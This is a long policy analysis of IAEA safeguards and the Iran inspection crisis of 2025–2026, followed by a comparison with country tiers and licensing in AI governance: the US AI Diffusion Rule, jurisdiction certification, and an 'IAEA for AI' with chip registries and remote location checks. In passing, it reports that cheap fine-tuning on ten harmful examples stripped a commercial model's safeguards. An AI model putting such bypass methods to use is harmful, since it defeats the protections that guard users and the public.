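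Some of the secrecy is justified, because the plans draw on commercial and security information that states supply in confidence, and a published list of coverage goals would show a government which path inspectors watch least. These reasons do not apply to an auditor with access to the files, who could compare pairs of similar states and report only whether the differences followed the rules. Nor do they apply to the number of inspection days, since each government already knows how many it has received. Two states with similar reactors could compare their counts without the Secretariat's help and ask in Vienna about any large gap.

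## Iran, Russia and the state-level concept in 2025 and 2026

Russia's government did not adopt the compromise that Russian and American experts had drafted in 2020. In 2025 and 2026 it again demanded that the Board of Governors decide on the state-level concept (SLC). In those years the Board also passed four resolutions on Iran, one of the states the IAEA had watched most closely. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear plants in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. By November 2026 the Bushehr power plant was the only place in Iran that inspectors still visited.

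### Russia's demand for a Board decision

In May 2025, Russia's representative, Mikhail Kondratenkov, told a preparatory meeting for the NPT Review Conference that Russia was still waiting for a comprehensive report on the SLC (*Statement by the Representative of the Russian Federation Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). Russia wanted the Board to approve a report covering every feature of the reform, the procedure for applying it, and the rights and duties of the Secretariat and member states. Kondratenkov repeated the demand at the Review Conference in May 2026, adding that until the Board received such a report, the use of state-level approaches (SLAs) remained "merely an experiment conducted by the Secretariat and interested States" (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*).

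By June 2024 the Secretariat had written state-level approaches (SLAs) for 135 states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA), so the practice is too widespread to be called an "experiment". Kondratenkov's claim makes more sense as a legal one, that the Board approved nothing when it took note of the Director General's report in 2014. But he did not ask the IAEA to withdraw the SLAs, and in 2025 he mentioned that Russia had given money and expertise to the agency's safeguards work. The phrase "interested States" also suggests that governments opt in, although the Secretariat writes each SLA as an internal document and needs no signature from the state.

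Russia has a reasonable case for a fuller account. The Secretariat finalised a new drafting procedure in 2024, ten years after the Board took note of the old one, but has not published the coverage goals it depends on. A report to the Board could explain how staff chose those goals without revealing which path inspectors watch least in any one country.

### Inspecting states for what their politicians say

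In March 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the international organisations in Vienna, called for stronger inspections in Western states that have no nuclear weapons but publicly debate acquiring them. According to TASS's *West's real threat to nuclear non-proliferation*, he argued that such talk by senior politicians goes against the NPT and asked the IAEA Secretariat to "exercise maximum vigilance" in those countries.

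The IAEA's rules give it no ground for inspecting a country more heavily because of what its politicians say. None of the six state-specific factors covers what politicians want, and intentions play no part in path analysis. A minister's call for a national bomb does not shorten any technical route to one. Russia itself had asked for the list of factors in 2012 because it feared subjective judgements. Two months after Ulyanov's remarks, Kondratenkov told the Review Conference that safeguards must respect the presumption of innocence, which is hard to reconcile with increasing inspections in response to a speech.

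The rules would allow a narrower version of the request. A public debate can reveal technical facts, such as funding for enrichment research, and the IAEA may compare those facts with the state's declarations. Under an Additional Protocol (AP), it can also ask about the state's ten-year plans for its fuel cycle. But Ulyanov gave the debate itself as the reason for the request. If the Secretariat accepted that reason, it would have to decide which speeches were serious, in Iran as well as in Europe. The Board is made up of governments and is free to discuss such speeches, but talking about weapons does not in itself breach a safeguards agreement, which deals with nuclear material.

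Russia's Kondratenkov also told the conference that Australia's planned nuclear submarines would place an additional burden on safeguards. This complaint fits the rules better, because the submarines' reactors would bring a new kind of nuclear material into Australia, and the Secretariat could take that into account whatever Australian ministers thought about weapons.

### What the 2015 deal added

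Iran has accepted far closer monitoring through negotiation than any inspection plan could have imposed. In 2015 it agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief and let the IAEA verify the limits. According to Ulyanov (2025), in *Statement by Permanent Representative of Russia to the International Organizations in Vienna*, the IAEA then had its clearest picture of Iran's nuclear work. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran ended the extra monitoring in February 2021. The table draws partly on the IAEA's June 2026 report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

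| Measure | Source of the duty | Position after February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting reports, inspections at declared plants | CSA | Continued until June 2025 |
| Design information as soon as Iran decides to build a plant | Modified Code 3.1, a rule in the arrangements that accompany the CSA | Iran stopped; the IAEA holds that it had no right to |
| Declarations on research and equipment makers, complementary access | AP, which Iran applied without ratifying it | Iran stopped |
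| Access to workshops that make and assemble centrifuges | 2015 deal | Iran stopped |
| Caps of 3.67% on enrichment and 300 kg on the stock of enriched uranium | 2015 deal | Iran exceeded them |

A state-level safeguards approach (SLA) could not have given inspectors access to a centrifuge workshop, because it gives them no powers beyond those in Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement. Iran had no SLA in June 2024, but inspections there still changed with its nuclear programme. In a March 2025 speech to the Board, *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, Ulyanov (2025) noted that Iran had let the Secretariat adapt its checks as production of uranium enriched to 60% increased.

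Technical facts alone would justify close attention to that uranium. The standard measure of enrichment effort is separative work, W:

W = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the weights of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are their shares of uranium-235. Making 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units of work if the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235. Making it from 1.75 kg of 60% uranium, with tails that contain 20%, takes about 2.2 units, so a state that holds 60% uranium has already done almost all the work of enriching it to 90%.

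The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 41.7 kg of uranium at 60% enrichment, so Iran had about 10.6 significant quantities. An analyst who knew nothing about Iran's foreign policy would still have made it a high priority for inspection. In his March speech, Ulyanov objected to the Director General's "serious concern" that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons enriching to 60%, calling it a political judgement. The concern is a judgement, but the Secretariat can plan inspections from the measured enrichment level.

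### The comprehensive report of 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General to assess whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material, "based on all information available". The Secretariat's answer, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 31 May 2025), concluded that Iran had still not credibly explained nuclear material and activities at three undeclared places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It assessed that these places had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

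Ulyanov had criticized the project before the report appeared. He argued that information from third parties was not a reliable basis for conclusions and that the Secretariat was passing it off as "all available information relevant to safeguards". He complained that nobody had agreed on goals or guidelines for the report, and that the Board had closed the remaining questions about Iran in December 2015. He also argued that the IAEA could not assess whether a state without an AP had undeclared activities.

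His last argument is partly right. Without an AP, the IAEA cannot give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared activities, as it has said about Iran. But it can still conclude that some exist, because uranium particles on a wall in an undeclared building are evidence that nuclear material was there, with or without an AP.

The complaint about third-party information is stronger, but it does not invalidate the evidence. Israel's prime minister publicly named Turquzabad as a secret nuclear store in 2018, and IAEA inspectors later found uranium particles in their own samples from the site. The IAEA might never have received a tip about a similar warehouse in a state friendly to Israel, but that problem would exist even if every country had the same inspection schedule.

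Ulyanov's point about 2015 is weaker, because the Board's case concerned Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019. The complaint about missing guidelines does not account for the Board's resolution, which set out the subject of the assessment and asked for an account of Iran's cooperation. Iran replied in its Vienna mission's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the IAEA had no evidence of diversion to military purposes, which it said confirmed the peaceful nature of its programme. But a lack of evidence that declared stocks were diverted does not explain uranium at undeclared places.

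On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The same day Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June.

### Bombing and the loss of access

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

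Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA, the June attacks affected an unfinished research reactor and seven facilities that held nuclear material, and Iran later reported that the new plant at Isfahan had also been attacked. The other thirteen were unaffected. In September 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections.

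| Period | Nine affected facilities | Thirteen unaffected facilities |
|---|---|---|
| June to early September 2025 | No access | Bushehr, in late August |
| September 2025 to February 2026 | No access | At least one visit to each, except the planned Karun power plant |
| March to early June 2026 | No access | Bushehr, from 1 to 3 June |
| Last quarter before the November 2026 Board meeting | No access | Bushehr only |

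The February figure comes from PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. In November 2025, the Russian IAEA delegation's *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025) argued that nothing in Grossi's latest report called for a new resolution. The Board passed one anyway, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Iran still allowed some visits until the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA then stopped all inspections in Iran for about three months.

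Inspectors have never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. In its November 2026 report, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats think it is in a tunnel complex where Iran also stored highly enriched uranium. Under modified Code 3.1, the rule in dispute, Iran would have had to describe the plant as soon as it decided to build it. That notice would probably have told inspectors where the plant was before the bombing began.

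Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Ulyanov (2026), in *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, accepted in June that Iran's safeguards agreement was binding but argued that it did not foresee or regulate such an emergency. The agreement does not regulate inspectors' safety or guarantees against further attack, but the IAEA cites Article 68, which requires a report "without delay" on the affected facilities and their material. Iran could send a report without admitting anyone to a bombed building, and it had promised one in Cairo.

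### No conclusion on the missing uranium

In June 2026 France, Germany, Britain and the United States told the Board that the IAEA could not draw a safeguards conclusion for 2025 on the declared Iranian material it had been unable to verify. That material includes about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to their statement, the FCDO's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The IAEA had warned Iran of this outcome in January.

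The lack of a conclusion does not mean the IAEA found that Iran diverted the uranium. The agency has lost what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera records that links one stocktaking to the next. Its guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, and by mid-November 2026 inspectors had gone 17 months without a check. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, but not what the vehicles carried.

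Restoring access might not be enough to account for all of Iran's 60% enriched uranium. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the IAEA estimated the remaining 8 kg from operating records. If inspectors returned and found 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. Some of it might lie under rubble or have leaked from damaged containers, and some might have left the site. A gap of that size would be alarming in an undamaged store, where the material sits in countable containers, but after a bombing inspectors would also have to estimate how much the explosions had destroyed or scattered.

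Ukraine, which lost the broader conclusion because of the war with Russia, is a partial comparison, since Iran was never a candidate for that conclusion in these years. In both cases, the IAEA applied the principle that inspectors cannot vouch for material they have not checked, even though the West supports Ukraine's government and was fighting Iran's.

### The Board's votes and the deadlock

Russia and China voted against all four of the Board's resolutions on Iran.

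| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Asked for quarterly reports, including details of the uranium stock | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Called on Iran to account for its enriched uranium and admit inspectors | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Asked the Director General to report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

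The June 2026 count comes from JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. The September referral was the first in 20 years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. It was unlikely to lead to action, because Russia and China can veto any Security Council resolution. Russia, China and Iran said in a statement that the referral lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

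Russia's complaints about these votes weaken its demand for a Board decision on the SLC. In June 2026 Ulyanov accused the sponsors of "relying on the numerical majority of Western states" in the Board after the United States had failed to advance its agenda on Iran at the Review Conference. The same majority could approve an SLC that Russia dislikes, giving it the formal mandate that Russia says it lacks. Russia may still prefer an open vote to internal decisions, because governments would have to defend their positions on the record. That is a better argument for publishing more about the method than for letting the Board settle it.

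Ulyanov also blamed the resolutions for making matters worse. The timing supports him on the Cairo agreement but less so on the June 2025 attack, because Israel could not have prepared such a campaign in the one day after the vote. He may still be right that Israel used the finding as a justification.

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections were expected to go ahead. By November the talks had stalled. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported that the Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over. He suspected that the request for inspections was meant to show how well American weapons had worked.

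That suspicion reflects a real difficulty. The United States sits on the Board that receives the Director General's reports, so an accurate account of damaged plants could also help one of the attackers choose targets. Russia had earlier taken the opposite position. In September 2025 Ulyanov regretted that Grossi's report had left out details of the destruction, because delegations could have used them to estimate the work Iran faced.

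At the Board's November 2026 meeting, Russia, China and Iran said inspectors could fully return only after hostilities ended, all threats were removed and there were "convincing guarantees" against new attacks, according to Vesti Kavkaza. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the four Western powers answered that no technical reason prevented access. Both claims can be true, since a site may be safe to enter one day and still be a target the next week. The IAEA cannot supply the guarantees Iran wants. In its report for the meeting, it proposed "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times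 of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

### Tailoring and wartime access

The old Safeguards Criteria would not have worked any better in this war. They set the same monthly goal for highly enriched uranium and depended on the same right of entry. Inspectors lost access because of the bombing and Iran's decisions about which sites to open, and a different inspection schedule would not have changed either.

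Iran is also a poor test of whether the IAEA treats similar states alike, because no other state without nuclear weapons had a stock of uranium enriched to 60%. The case shows that technical facts can lead to close attention, but not how the Secretariat would treat two countries with ordinary reactors and different political alliances.

When war cuts off inspectors' access, the last verified inventory becomes the baseline for later checks, and less frequent inspections mean that baseline is likely to be older. Iran's highly enriched uranium was checked frequently, so the IAEA had a recent figure when the bombing began. For spent fuel under a yearly goal, the last full check could be almost a year old, or about six months old on average if war is equally likely to start at any time. Seals and cameras help fill that gap only if someone can read them afterwards. The IAEA's case for fewer visits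 assumed that inspectors could return and restore the old level of checking if doubts arose, but this has become impossible at some sites in both Ukraine and Iran.

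## Country tiers in AI policy, 2023 to 2026

A country tier is a class of countries to which a rule attaches its own duties or permissions. In January 2025 the US government sorted the world's countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. It withdrew the rule four months later, before companies had to comply. Researchers had also proposed international bodies that would certify whole countries as responsible places to develop AI, or inspect AI companies much as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. These are the main attempts so far to use country tiers in AI policy.

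### What a licence could attach to

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Under frontier AI licensing, a developer would need a regulator's approval before training or releasing such a model, much as a company needs approval before starting up a nuclear reactor.

Most proposals use computing power as the trigger, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Belfield (2024), a Cambridge researcher, explains why in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Regulators often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, so they need something they can measure beforehand. More computing power has generally produced more capable models. Frontier training also needs huge clusters of specialised chips, which few companies can afford and which are hard to hide. Belfield acknowledges that the case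 weakens if developers find much more efficient methods or learn to spread training over many small sites.

| Unit | What triggers or limits the duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Computing power used in training | EU AI Act |
| Developer | Plans for large training runs, security against theft | Belfield's proposed pre-approval of training runs |
| Data centre | Number of chips, security, customers | Approved operators under the AI Diffusion Rule |
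| Country | Where a buyer or its parent company is based | Chip limits under the AI Diffusion Rule |

The European Union's AI Act, a current law, bases its duties on the model. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, though the developer can contest this. The duties then fall on the developer, whichever country it is based in, but the Act does not require a licence. GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10^25 operations, would be above the European threshold but below the 10^26 that he describes as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

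Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that such thresholds miss changes made to a model after training. He cites an experiment in which further training on ten harmful examples, costing less than 20 cents, compromised a commercial model's safeguards. That is too little training to trigger any threshold based on computing power.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), already required licences to send advanced chips to China and some other countries, but it found that Chinese companies had been buying them through subsidiaries elsewhere. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025, therefore extended the licence requirement worldwide, with exceptions that varied by country.

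| Group | Members | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allied | The United States and 18 others | No licence needed if the buyer certifies how it will use them |
| Middle | All remaining countries, about 150 | Licences normally granted up to a national limit and refused above it |
| Embargoed | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Licences normally refused |

The 18 others were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A buyer's treatment depended on both its location and its headquarters, so the German subsidiary of a Chinese company faced the same presumption of refusal as its parent.

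BIS set two tests for the allied group. The government had to have measures that prevented the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use AI for the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. An outsider could check much of the first test against a country's export laws. The second is openly political and would not fit among the IAEA's six state-specific factors. But BIS was applying American export law, which serves American interests, and did not claim to be a neutral inspector.

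Each middle-group country could receive chips with a combined 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) between 2025 and 2027. A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, runs at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The limit therefore equaled about 50,000 H100s.

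A company that put all 50,000 chips in one cluster and ran them at 40% of top speed could have completed 10^26 operations in about 58 days. BIS intended the limit to allow any model short of the frontier, which it expected to keep moving. The national limit was the same for India as for Luxembourg, because it took no account of population or existing data centres.

The rule also required licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced models. BIS would normally refuse licences to companies based outside the allied group. The rule exempted weights that a developer had already published, and raised the threshold for control as better published models appeared.

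### How approved operators could exceed the limit

The national limit applied only to chips that buyers obtained through ordinary licences. The table converts the other routes into H100s.

| Route into a middle-group country | Limit | In H100s | Counts against the national limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, by any one buyer | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 a year | No |
| Ordinary licences, all buyers together | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
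| The same, after security assurances from the government | Up to 1,580 million TPP | 100,000 | Yes |
| One national validated end user | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| One universal validated end user | 7% of the company's own computing power | Depends on the company | No |

A national validated end user was a company that BIS had approved to run data centres in a particular country. Companies from anywhere outside the embargoed group could apply, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the Emirati company G42 as an example. By the second quarter of 2025, a single approved company could have held more chips than the national limit allowed to all ordinary buyers in the country, and by 2027 more than six times as many. BIS set the ceilings for approved companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most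 advanced models to need.

Universal status was open only to companies based in the allied group, such as the large American cloud providers. It let a company build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group under one authorisation, but the company could keep no more than 25% of its computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 in Switzerland, and would have needed data centres in at least four middle-group countries to use its full 25%.

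In return, operators accepted conditions on each site. The copy of the regulation in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a collection of AI laws and policies, includes these duties:

- an account of the chips at each facility every six months, with losses, breakdowns and resales;
- a yearly check of security by an accredited outside assessor;
- records kept for five years and open to BIS audits;
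- no ties to the military or intelligence services of embargoed countries.

The chip accounts resembled nuclear material accountancy, since an operator had to explain what had happened to every chip it had received but no longer had. Applicants for national status also had to show how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for instance by measuring how quickly the chips responded to nearby servers.

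A company's National status still depended on an arrangement between its host government and the US government. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke that status, however well the company had protected its chips.

### Objections and withdrawal

The sorting of countries into tiers drew protests. On the day the US government announced the rule, European Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič issued a joint statement of concern about its limits on some member states. They argued that the European Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Only ten of the Union's 27 members were in the allied group, so the rule treated members differently even though goods move freely among them.

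According to The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the allied group consisted of countries that had explicitly aligned themselves with Washington against China. The second of BIS's tests partly supports this reading, but alignment alone does not explain the list, which left out Poland, a close US military ally. BIS did not explain individual cases, so excluded governments could not tell which test they had failed. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) adds that the rule gave middle-group countries, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", no path into the allied group.

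Other critics worried about the market. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* warned of an "artificial scarcity" of chips in the middle group, with a few American companies deciding which countries got them. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, also opposed the rule. The AI developer Anthropic supported it. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential to competing with China and curbing chip smuggling, and asked the government to strengthen it.

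Gomes reports that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, or about 5,300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. The case shows that smuggling was a real problem, but it is weaker evidence for national limits, because a smuggler needs only one dishonest buyer and chips can be smuggled out of a country that is far below its limit.

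On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule's withdrawal in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). According to Kharon, the Trump administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of governments by placing their countries in a second tier. The withdrawal shows how unpopular the tiers were, but not how well they would have limited the spread of chips, because no country ever reached its limit.

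### Chip exports after May 2025

BIS ended the rule in practice by announcing that it would not enforce it, but on 28 July 2025 an online copy of the federal regulations, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), still listed the allied group.

When BIS withdrew the rule, it issued three guidance documents, listed in Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). They covered the use of chips to train AI models, ways for companies to prevent diversion, and advanced chips made in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the result as more checking by exporters and more room for cooperation with countries that the rule would have limited. Exporters had to do this checking for customers in every country.

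The United States still sorts countries, though, because the older licence rule remained. According to the law firm King & Spalding, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to countries on three US lists of higher-risk countries, with exceptions for close partners. The lists, Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, cover national security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes. Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, which had shared the middle group, were again treated differently, as exporters needed a licence for Saudi Arabia but not for Switzerland. In January 2026, BIS also eased restrictions on the bottom group when it began to consider licences for certain chips for China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal.

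The Commerce Department has also worked on a replacement, but denied that it would bring back the old rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The ideas under discussion would let exporters send up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to any country under a simplified procedure, while larger buyers would have to commit to building infrastructure in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change*. Order size would matter more than before, and even traditional allies would face a complicated process for large purchases.

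### Certifying whole jurisdictions

With export controls, one government decides how to treat other countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, instead proposed that states set up an International AI Organisation to certify jurisdictions rather than companies or AI projects. A country would earn certification by regulating its own developers to an agreed international standard.

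The idea of assessing how well a country oversees its companies comes from other industries. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, audits states' supervision of their airlines rather than the airlines themselves. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, reviews countries' laws and enforcement and publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks are then more cautious about business with the listed countries.

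Trade restrictions would enforce the AI certificate. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. A government that left its developers unregulated would risk its whole economy's access to those markets. The organisation would judge laws and enforcement, so national regulators would keep the sensitive job of examining models and data centres.

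### An IAEA for AI

In mid-2023 several academics, companies and public figures, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, called for an AI body modelled on the IAEA. Belfield wrote one of the more detailed proposals in September 2024 and released it in July 2025. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share in the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy.

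The agency would inspect firms and facilities such as large computing clusters. Belfield contrasts this with the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose, which would monitor jurisdictions, though he describes the difference as a spectrum. His plan starts with easy checks, such as comparing a company's published safety policy with what it did. Remote monitoring would follow, using cryptographic methods that show whether chips are busy without revealing what they are computing. Inspectors would visit the largest data centres only later, and might open randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

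His comparison fits the IAEA of the 1980s better than today's IAEA, which also draws conclusions about whole states. An agency modelled on the current IAEA would assess countries as well as inspect data centres.

Belfield's plan would use trade to distinguish between countries. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement similar to Article III of the NPT, which allows nuclear exports only to states that accept safeguards. States whose domestic rules did not meet the agency's standards could not import large quantities of the most advanced chips. Stockpiling would not get around this limit, because each generation of chips soon goes out of date.

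The agreement would begin with a registry that tracked each advanced chip from factory to scrapping. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry: Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The registry would help inspectors look for undeclared sites. If it showed 100,000 chips delivered to a country whose declared data centres held 80,000, they would know to ask about the other 20,000.

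An inspector's server could help locate a chip by sending it a coded challenge and timing the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip 1,000 km away would need at least about 10 milliseconds to answer. A fast answer proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may only be due to a busy network. Belfield estimates that a chip diverted from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late. The true delay would be thousands of times longer, which makes the method easier to use than he suggests.

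He answers three objections to the nuclear analogy. Critics say governments do not agree on the danger, but he expects tests of new models to supply evidence. They consider the IAEA a failure, and he disagrees. They also point out that AI is software, which nobody can weigh or lock in a storeroom. He replies that training needs expensive chips and enormous amounts of electricity, both of which inspectors can find.

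That last reply applies to training but not to the finished model. An inventory would reveal a stolen chip, as it would stolen plutonium, but not stolen model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. An agency could count chips as the IAEA counts fuel assemblies, but it would have to protect weights by other means.

Belfield also concedes that his agreement could seem to divide countries unfairly, as critics say the NPT does. He thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. The current controls already shut some countries out, though, and his agreement would at least give them conditions to meet. Gomes also wants an institution with functions like the IAEA's, but would rely on security features built into chips so that countries without large data centres could keep using openly published models.

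### Sorting for access and sorting for inspection

The IAEA and the American rule both put countries in groups, but a country's group decided different things.

| Scheme | What a country's standing decides | How it can improve |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA's broader conclusion | How closely inspectors check declared material | Bring an Additional Protocol into force and give no sign of hidden or diverted material |
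| AI Diffusion Rule | How many chips its ordinary buyers can import | Government assurances could double the limit, but not move it into the allied group |
| Trager and colleagues' certification | Whether certified countries trade with it in AI goods and chips | Regulate developers to the international standard |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Whether it can import many advanced chips | Meet the agency's standards and let it verify them |

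In nuclear trade, the IAEA Secretariat decides how closely to inspect a state, and exporting governments decide what to sell it. Governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, made an Additional Protocol a condition for enrichment technology. A state without the broader conclusion receives more inspection but keeps its reactors. By contrast, a Swiss company that reached its limit under the Diffusion Rule could not have bought more chips unless it was approved as an operator.

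The Diffusion Rule also varied how closely companies were checked by country group, though less visibly. A company in the allied group could buy chips after giving the exporter a one-time certificate, which the exporter had to send to BIS only if the company's total reached about 16,000 H100s. An approved national operator in the middle group had to report its chips and customers every six months. Middle-group companies accepted closer checks to obtain more chips, whereas a state that accepts wider IAEA access under an Additional Protocol can earn fewer inspections.

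## Licensing AI by country or by facility

An AI licensing scheme could use a country's standing to decide what companies in that country may build, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, or only to decide how closely inspectors check them. The IAEA's state-level concept (SLC) affects only inspection, so the agency's experience is a better guide to the second kind of scheme.

### Three designs

Suppose a scheme requires a licence for any data centre with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips. Its designers could treat countries in three ways.

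| Design | What a country's standing changes | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Facility rule: the same duties for every large site | Nothing | Safeguards Criteria |
| Country permissions: limits set by country tier | Whether a site may operate, or how large it may grow | Conditions that exporting governments attach to nuclear sales |
| Varied inspection: one threshold everywhere, with effort varied by country | How often and how closely inspectors check | SLC |

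The state-level concept affects how often and how closely inspectors check a state, but not what the state may build. Only varying inspections by country resembles it. A cap on chips for one class of countries limits what companies there may do, however well they behave.

The facility rule also treats states alike, but it includes nothing like the IAEA's evaluation of the whole state. Inspectors would visit only the sites that operators declare, as IAEA inspectors did in Iraq before 1991.

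The state-level concept is only a partial model for licensing AI, because the IAEA does not license anything. National regulators decide whether a reactor may run, and the IAEA verifies the nuclear material in it. AI oversight could divide the work in the same way, with national regulators granting licences on common conditions and an international inspectorate deciding how much checking each country needs.

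### The six factors applied to AI

The inspectorate would need a list of permitted reasons for inspecting one country more than another. The IAEA's six state-specific factors are a natural starting point.

| IAEA factor | Counterpart in AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and conclusion | Whether a treaty covers all large data centres or only listed ones; whether inspectors found signs of others | No such treaty exists |
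| Fuel cycle and technical capabilities | Chips, data centres, electricity supply, chip factories, engineers | No fixed quantity like 8 kg of plutonium |
| National accounting system | National register of chips | Companies hold the records |
| Measures the IAEA can use | Cameras, power meters, activity logs, unannounced visits | Secure location checks built into chips are still in development |
| Cooperation | Prompt reports, visas, answers to questions | A company's delay may not be its government's fault |
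| IAEA's experience in the state | Unresolved discrepancies, access problems | None in the first years |

The fuel-cycle factor is the hardest to apply to AI. Analysts could list routes to an unlicensed training run, such as moving declared chips to a hidden site, misusing a licensed data centre or smuggling chips in. But the IAEA's test of whether a route takes five years or less would be useless, because a company that already has enough chips could finish a large run in months.

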